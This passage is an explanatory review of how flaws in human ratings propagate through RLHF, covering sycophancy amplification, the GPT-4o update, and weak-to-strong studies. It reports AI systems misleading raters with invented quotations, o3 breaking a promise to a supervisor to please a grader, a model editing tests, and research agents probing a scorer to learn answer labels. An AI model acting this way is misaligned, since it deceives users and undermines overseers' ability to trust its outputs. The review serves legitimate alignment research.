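Ratings can also be unreliable because raters use AI to produce them. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for handing the work to AI. One contractor said that people did this "all the time", and another admitted to it and shared a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

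Internal instructions describe AI detection tools as unreliable and tell the people who check this work not to use them. Checkers look instead for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Nobody has published how many ratings AI produced, and any count would leave out the cases that checkers miss.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. They are probably right, because random choices only dilute the other ratings, and the other raters easily outvote one who reverses every choice.

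Copying from AI can do more harm, even when raters mean well, because it turns separate mistakes into shared ones. In the panel of 11 independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If five of them instead paste in the verdict of the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only about 73% of the time. Yet the average agreement between two panel members rises from 58% to 66%, so a developer who monitored agreement would think the ratings had improved. If the chatbot is the model in training, the process is literally circular, because part of the model's reward comes from its own verdicts.

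AI judges' preferences are not necessarily more stable than people's. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this. But DeepSeek-R1, which accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier answer included reasons, did so 51.7% of the time when that answer contained only its choice. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small open models come to agree confidently on something false when they discuss a claim with one another.

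### Scoring answers without an answer key

Developers might want to catch careless or dishonest raters on questions that the developers themselves cannot answer. Economists have worked on this problem for about two decades under the name of peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Someone who has looked at the question knows something about what others will see in it, so their answer should score higher than a random click.

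Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give the answer they gave. It then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant scores

log P(first answer, given second answer) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, its author earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The author of an uninformative answer earns nothing.

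Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive and then retrained it on these scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and would have been far too weak to work as an ordinary judge. Their guarantee of honesty assumes that the participants and experts start with the same expectations, or that they are numerous and varied. It does not cover participants who collude, and contractors who all consult the same chatbot would predict one another's answers very well even without colluding.

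The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for two things: an answer, and a guess at what share of people will give each answer. The score is

log(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) + a score for how accurate your own prediction was

The predicted share is an average (a geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well when it is more common than predicted. Suppose we ask 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and they expect 90% of people to say the same. The other 40 know the capital is Canberra and that people mix the two up, so they expect 70% to say yes.

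| Answer | People | Score for surprise | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.62 |
| No | 40 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.92 |

The method picks the minority's correct answer, where a majority vote would have picked the wrong one, because the people who knew the answer also knew about the majority's mistake. This makes the method attractive for dealing with shared errors, but it works only if someone knows the right answer.

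In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the truth serum as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They gave a small language model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses. Each response had to give an answer and predict what percentage of people would say "true". They scored each response against the others and trained the model to favour the ones that scored best. The scoring used no human ratings or answer key.

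When the user voiced an opinion, the model changed its answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of four other models given the same true-or-false test, only Phi-3 clearly improved, and the researchers had used correct answers to choose which version of it to keep. It is also unclear why the method works, because rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score did, and the theory does not explain this.

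Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that such a score rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so a model with false beliefs would keep them. The score also cannot distinguish a group that tells the truth from one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they believe, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every score the same. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

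The same limits would apply to human raters. If all of them believe that every fourth year is a leap year and expect everyone else to agree, they all score zero, and the scores don't reveal the error. If one rater in 100 dissents when the others expected one in 1,000, the dissenter scores about 2.3 for surprise, but would score the same with a crank theory as with the correct rule. Truth serums can give raters a reason to be honest, which would help with the contractors in Cox's report, but they do not correct honest mistakes.

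### Finding out whether errors are random or shared

To settle the question for a particular field, researchers would first need to repeat some comparisons and see how often raters contradict themselves. Raters who often switch are guessing or have no view, but even a rater who never switches may be wrong every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret a word like "helpful" if each rater sticks to one interpretation.

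The decisive measurement is how often raters make the same mistakes, which requires a withheld answer key and several raters per item. If two raters are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of items. If both are wrong on 12%, their errors have a correlation of (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, and combining ratings by vote will improve accuracy much less. Researchers can then add raters and see whether the majority's error rate keeps falling or levels off. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) did something like this for panels of AI judges on seven benchmarks. Its formula uses the measured correlation to predict how much error consensus cannot remove, and its predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. Researchers would have to measure the correlation separately for each kind of item, including answers from the model in training.

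An experiment can reveal some of the errors raters share, even without an answer key. Researchers could write two equally correct versions of an answer, one confident and one hesitant, and randomly show each rater one of them. Suppose several hundred raters take part, and 70% of those shown the confident version call it accurate, compared with 55% of those shown the hesitant one. Tone almost certainly caused the difference, which means the raters share a bias toward confident answers. This method finds only the biases that researchers think to test.

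How practical this is depends on the field. Computer programs are easy to check with hidden tests. Checking the replies that the three psychiatrists rated would require following real users for months to learn who sought help and who got worse. The psychiatrists might still disagree about how to weigh those outcomes, but they could find out which of their expectations had been wrong.

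## What training does to the errors in the ratings

When raters share a mistake, training can reproduce it in the model at about the same rate, remove it, or amplify it until a slight preference among raters becomes something the model does nearly every time. The result depends on how the mistake relates to the reward and how strongly training optimizes for that reward.

### When a flaw spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training makes a flaw more common. Their flaw is agreement with a user's false belief, but the argument works for any other. Let k be 1/β, so that a larger k means a weaker drift penalty and more optimisation pressure. The policy that does best under that penalty reweights every answer by the exponential of its reward:

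π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(k·r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(k·r) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let g be 1 for an answer with the flaw and 0 for an answer without it. The flaw's share before training is the average of g. Its share after training is the average of g·exp(k·r), divided by Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

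change in share = (average of g·exp(k·r) − average of g × average of exp(k·r)) / Z = Cov(g, exp(k·r)) / Z

with all averages taken over the starting policy's answers. Z is always positive, so the flaw spreads exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight exp(k·r), meaning that flawed answers tend to carry more weight than the rest. Correctness does not appear in the formula.

In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can, which is false. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and raters prefer the agreeable wrong answer to the correction by 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the wrong answer ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the correction, and training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 to the power k. The last column of the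 table shows the result if raters instead prefer the correction by 60 to 40.

| Optimisation pressure k | Wrong answers, if raters prefer them 60 to 40 | Wrong answers, if raters prefer the correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

Whether most of the verdicts are right or wrong determines the direction of the change, and the pressure determines its size. In the last column, the model ends up almost always right even though 40% of the verdicts are wrong. In the middle column, at most 60% of the verdicts are wrong, and the model ends up almost always wrong.

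### When it does not spread

For a flaw that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its share is also

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the flaw's share before training, m₁ is the average of exp(k·r) among flawed answers and m₀ is the average among the others. The flaw therefore does not grow if m₁ is no larger than m₀. Under weak pressure, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers in each group dominate its average, and the comparison can come out differently.

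For example, suppose raters prefer nine out of ten agreeable answers to a correction by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth, which is crude flattery, by 99 to 1. Relative to the correction, the nine score 0.41 each and the tenth scores −4.60, so the average is slightly below zero. Very gentle training makes agreeable answers a little rarer. But at a pressure of 1 their share rises from 30% to 37%, and at 5 it reaches 75%, because training has nearly eliminated the crude flattery and made the other agreeable answers more common. Tyre predicted much the same in his dialogue with Wentworth, where raters catch the obvious mistakes and reward the subtle ones.

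A few excellent answers can also reverse the growth of a flaw. Suppose every agreeable answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 3. Agreeable answers have the higher average score, and at a pressure of 0.5 their share rises to 34%. At a pressure of 2 it falls to 7%, because the clear corrections then make up most of the answers.

The factor p × (1 − p) gives some protection to a model that already knows the answer. Shapira and colleagues write that the effect almost disappears if the starting policy is confident whatever the user believes, but this stops holding as the pressure increases. If the policy starts by agreeing in 1 of every 1,000 answers and raters again favour agreement by 60 to 40, the share of answers that agree is still below 1% at a pressure of 5. At a pressure of 10 it is 5.5%, more than fifty times the starting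 share.

Some developers skip the last stage of training. Instead, the policy writes N answers, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. The covariance result has a counterpart here, with an answer's rank among the policy's answers in place of the exponential of its reward. Since only the ranking matters, a tiny bias can do as much damage as a large one. If 30% of answers are wrong and every wrong answer scores slightly higher than every correct one, the highest-scoring of four answers is wrong 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

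### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the condition is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer or challenged the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This proportion was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

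A different model then wrote N answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The theory predicts this, but the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test mainly shows that the reward model's bias carries over to another model's answers. The model that wrote the answers also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

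The figure of 30 to 40% is rough. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging style. In some prompts the user suggests the right answer, and another prompt is about the model's favourite colour, where agreeing would hardly be an error. But the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, and optimisation should make sycophancy rarer on those.

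The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop the growth. It subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the muscle example, this comes to ln 1.5 at every pressure, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The share of wrong answers then stays at 30%, so the penalty prevents training from making the model worse but doesn't improve it. Of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

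Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. They worry that a policy under optimization pressure would exploit mistakes in whatever program detects agreement. Another problem, closer to the circularity objection, is that the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. Somebody therefore has to know which beliefs are false, and the ratings can't supply this knowledge because they are what needs correcting.

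### Errors that the reward model adds

So far this section has assumed that the reward model reproduces raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models also make mistakes of their own, and developers noticed those first. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied what they called over-optimisation. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the score from that model kept rising, but the score from the large model rose for a while and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

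This is partly why developers penalise drift and sometimes stop training early. But the large model stood in for the raters and was right by definition, so the experiment could measure how far a policy strays from what raters would say, but not detect mistakes the raters themselves would make. This kind of over-optimisation is also easier to notice, because fresh raters will dislike the outputs, whereas raters who share a mistake will like the outputs more and more.

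### Answers that became harder to judge

Wen and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this second kind of failure. The policies were small open models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, one policy was trained with a reward model specialised in judging such arguments, and another with a general reward model that had learned from users of the public website Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to rate answers for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. The raters were timed and did not have the answer keys. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

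| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points for reading with the specialised reward model and by 18.3 for programming. In the top row, raters were less accurate than chance after training.

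Carelessness does not explain the extra mistakes. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds rather than 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after training than before, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

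Training changed the answers themselves. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes defended one option and ended up supporting the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more plausible. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all of the raters' tests, even though those tests were never used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the raters caught only the untrained model's mistake.

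Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key itself. The models then became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code, reproduced part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it was much less like ordinary RLHF than it appeared. The models they trained each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even the version that Wen and colleagues had released from before reinforcement learning answered B in 88.5% of cases.

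The cause seemed to be missing information. During training, the policy was given fewer than 500 of a typical passage's 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as not containing enough to settle the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

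Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the policy reason before it answered. In their version, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tested the newer model and the new prompts with the passage cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing information therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the decline in accuracy seems to have also depended on the older model or prompts.

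According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, because real raters often cannot check a long source. The reply has some merit, because people do approve answers about documents they have not read. But the original paper does not mention that the reward models never saw the passage. The specialised reward model learned from the verdicts of judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment. Those judges could not see the story either, but they had software that checked the quotations. The human raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes with the passage.

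Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that raters would judge the corrected model's answers accurately. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. In the programming task, they also found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, but they did not test how much either mattered. The programming result has a simpler explanation in any case, because the reward checked two easy tests and the model learned to pass easy tests.

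The original experiment is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers harder for people to catch, but its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. This is especially true of the reading task, where the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for user feedback.

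### The GPT-4o update

The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

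The arithmetic of the muscle example shows how a harmless-looking signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward puts the correction 0.3 above the agreeable answer, and the thumbs put the agreeable answer 0.41 above the correction. If the thumbs count at half weight, the correction still leads, and at a pressure of 10 the share of agreeable answers falls from 30% to 14%. At full weight, agreement leads by about 0.1 and its share rises to 55%. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published the weights.)

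OpenAI tested the update before release. The results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. That response was the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on it. Within two days of the full release, feedback from far more users had helped make the problem clear, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

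OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs reward. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The ratings in the GPT-4o case also came from users rather than hired raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows faster when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people with a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, the GPT-4o case overstates the danger of ratings by contractors, who judge other people's conversations. Contractors can also follow instructions to mark flattery down, as the leaked Project Lily guides suggest OpenAI's now do, and training then makes flattery rarer by the same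 arithmetic.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

In the covariance result, training only reweights answers that the starting policy already gives. A model that understood how it was graded could also work out which new answers the grader would accept. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

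The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies use the style the grader supposedly prefers, the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference does. The researchers chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better.

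They applied this to four stages of a single capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

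A second experiment made the conflict more serious. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
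|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. It had apparently been behaving all along as though it were graded only on finishing tasks. A test in which models could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested an open model that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems until it cheated by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the cheating model shifted towards the grader's preference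 by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

None of these graders was a person. The o3 run is also a single case, the tasks were mostly short programs, and the released model had further training. Programming tasks contain more clues about what a grader will check than casual conversations do. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on general habits of pleasing people when it chats.

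In this run, a model's behaviour came to depend on its beliefs about the grader without anyone intending it. This matters for human ratings because Yudkowsky's argument that errors in the ratings become the goal is most alarming if models come to care about their ratings, which Turner saw little reason to expect. If the same dependence arose under a reward model trained on ratings, the policy could exploit a shared blind spot even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. It would only need to learn about the blind spot, perhaps from published research on raters' biases. This is an inference, and nobody has yet run the experiment with a reward learned from people.

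### Measuring error growth in current systems

A company could measure how much rating errors grow by saving its model at several stages of a training run that uses human ratings. It would need questions with a withheld answer key, and raters who took no part in the training. Those raters would first compare right and wrong answers to each question, which would identify the questions on which most of them prefer the wrong answer.

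The company would then have to count the model's errors separately for the questions that raters get right and the ones they get wrong, because an overall error rate can hide an increase in errors on the questions raters get wrong. Suppose raters prefer the wrong answer by 60 to 40 on 35% of questions and the right answer by 60 to 40 on the rest, and the model starts out wrong 30% of the time on both kinds. At a pressure of 5, the model is wrong 76% of the time where raters prefer the wrong answer and 5% of the time where they prefer the right one. Its overall error rate is still 30%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that training had done nothing.

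The covariance formula predicts how much errors should grow, given the score gap and the pressure. If errors grew faster than that on the questions where raters are mistaken, likely causes would be the reward model's own errors or reward-seeking. A parallel run rewarded by the answer key would show how much of the change came from the ratings, as it did for Wen and colleagues. Timed raters could also judge wrong answers from each stage of training without knowing which stage each came from. If they approved a larger share of the later ones, training would be making errors harder to catch as well as changing how often they occur.

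About a thousand questions of each kind would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 39%. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they rarely have access to the intermediate versions of a commercial model, the ratings or the weights given to the different rewards. Højmark and colleagues could study o3 because OpenAI took part, and they want AI companies to start auditing models for reward-seeking throughout training.

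## Whether a model can become better than its raters

Training on flawed ratings makes some errors more common and others rarer, so a model could in principle become better than the people who rated it. The ceiling claim is that this cannot happen. Several experiments are relevant, though the best known is less conclusive than it seems.

### Summaries that raters preferred to human ones

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI used Reddit posts that included the poster's own one-line summary, and trained models on raters' comparisons of pairs of summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of one such model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' own about 70% of the time. They preferred those of a much smaller model trained on ratings 61% of the time. For a model about ten times the size of the smaller one, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was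 43%.

Length explains some of this. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Correcting for length lowered the 70% to 65%. The reward model also favored length more than people did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

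The model outperformed the people who wrote the summaries, not the people who rated them. Reddit users writing a quick line don't put in much effort, and OpenAI thought its models had probably not reached human level, because the human summaries were not the best that people could write. The ceiling claim is about the raters' judgement, and a rater can tell that one summary is better than another without having written either.

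The result cannot rebut the claim that there is no independent test. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defines the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The researchers trained raters to share those judgements, and raters supplied both the training data and the final verdicts. Suppose all the raters trusted summaries with specific details and rarely checked those details against the post. The model would learn to add details, some of them false, and the raters would prefer its summaries for that reason. They could prefer the model's summaries 70% of the time whether the summaries had improved or the model had only learned to exploit this habit.

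One test in the study did have an objectively correct answer. The researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, as if "my boss fired me" became "I fired my boss", and checked whether the reward model scored the original higher. The largest reward model did so 97.2% of the time. This is good evidence that its scores depended on who did what to whom, but the test covered one kind of mistake and evaluated the reward model rather than the finished summaries.

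### Chess players who outvote themselves

Chess avoids the problem because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on the written records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. They limited the games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models learned to predict the next character in the record of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

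The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine. The first two models played at about 1500, above every player they had learned from. The gap was large for the first model, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95%.

The effect depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks from its predictions. At temperature τ, a program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the players did. At a very low temperature, it nearly always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted.

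In one invented position, 40% of players find the good move and the rest make six different blunders, 10% each. In a second, 40% also find the good move, but 50% make the same blunder and 10% play something else.

| Temperature | Good move, if mistakes are scattered | Good move, if most mistakes are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost never |

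Optimisation has the same effect in RLHF. If three-quarters of raters prefer one answer and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, the trained model will almost always give that answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly imitates the mix of players, at a temperature of 1, cannot beat the best of them, because the average of the players' results is never higher than the best one. The proof assumes that every player contributes equally to every position. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best player if the players' errors differ. A single player who usually finds the best move and otherwise picks at random is enough for this. So is a group whose members are good at different things, say one at openings and one at endgames, and who play at random elsewhere.

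Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose by occasional blunders and that different players blunder in different positions.

The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated up to 1500 vary less in their mistakes, so a vote corrects less. They found less variety in the stronger groups' moves, but could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, and a small model that isn't shown the board might struggle to get far past 1500 whatever games it was trained on.

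Zhang and colleagues found that the model removes errors from moves that people already play, and they say it gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. The ceiling claim is therefore false if the ceiling is the best single player, but the chess models don't disprove it if the ceiling is the pooled verdict of all the players.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

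To be more accurate than its raters' pooled judgment, a model needs information that they did not give it, and the obvious source is pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human raters.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions. It made many mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
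3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 78% of the time, and the copy trained on correct answers is right 90% of the time. The student has gained 18 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

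When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about a tenth, and almost never more than a fifth. With the figures above, recovering a tenth of the gap would give 63% instead of 78%.

Burns and colleagues think the language results were good because the student could already do the tasks and only needed the labels to show which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student.

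The students still copied some errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the labels more closely. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding that point required the correct answers.

The reward-modelling result matters most here because RLHF depends on reward modelling, and there is no settled explanation for why that result was so much worse. The correct answers in this test were also human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have matched what a model can learn from raters. That would not show that it had surpassed them. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so they could not see how optimisation would affect the remaining errors.

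"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also lists two reasons why its setup may make the method look better than it is. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. And GPT-4's pretraining text contained plenty of human-level answers to similar questions, whereas no text contains superhuman ones. In a small experiment that addresses the second concern, a model pretrained on unlabeled images still did much better than the older image classifier that supervised it.

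### Nine agents and an answer key

By 2026, the reported performance gap recovered (PGR) was much higher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

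The best method partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance.

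The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score went up. Others ignored the weak supervisor and ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even agents that didn't cheat used the scores to tell good methods from bad ones, and people supervising a model on questions they cannot answer would have no such scores. The 0.97 is impressive as automated research, but it is much weaker evidence about supervision without an answer key than it appears.

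### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, drop the supervisor altogether. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of questions and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for labels with a high score on

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

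where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can guess any label after reading the rest. The second part uses very simple rules, for instance that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right.

The search goes like this:

1. Give eight questions random labels.
2. Pick another question, and choose the label that the model finds most probable given the labels so far.
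3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes revisiting questions that already have labels.

The rules alone could not determine which labels were right. For example, they allow a model to label "honesty is more harmless than lying" true and "lying is more harmless than honesty" false, but they also allow the reverse. The right labelling has the advantage because the model, from its pretraining, finds it more probable.

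The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels that people or benchmarks supplied.

| Question | Where the answer key came from | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | Published solutions, with an AI check of the steps | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true or a misconception? | The TruthfulQA benchmark | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
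| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | A vote of four raters | 65.5% (one rater per item) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | What the authors said about themselves | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

ICM beat crowd labels on the question about helpful replies, but the answer key was itself a vote by a small panel of raters. The result shows only that ICM predicted the panel's vote better than noisy single ratings did, and the panel may have been wrong.

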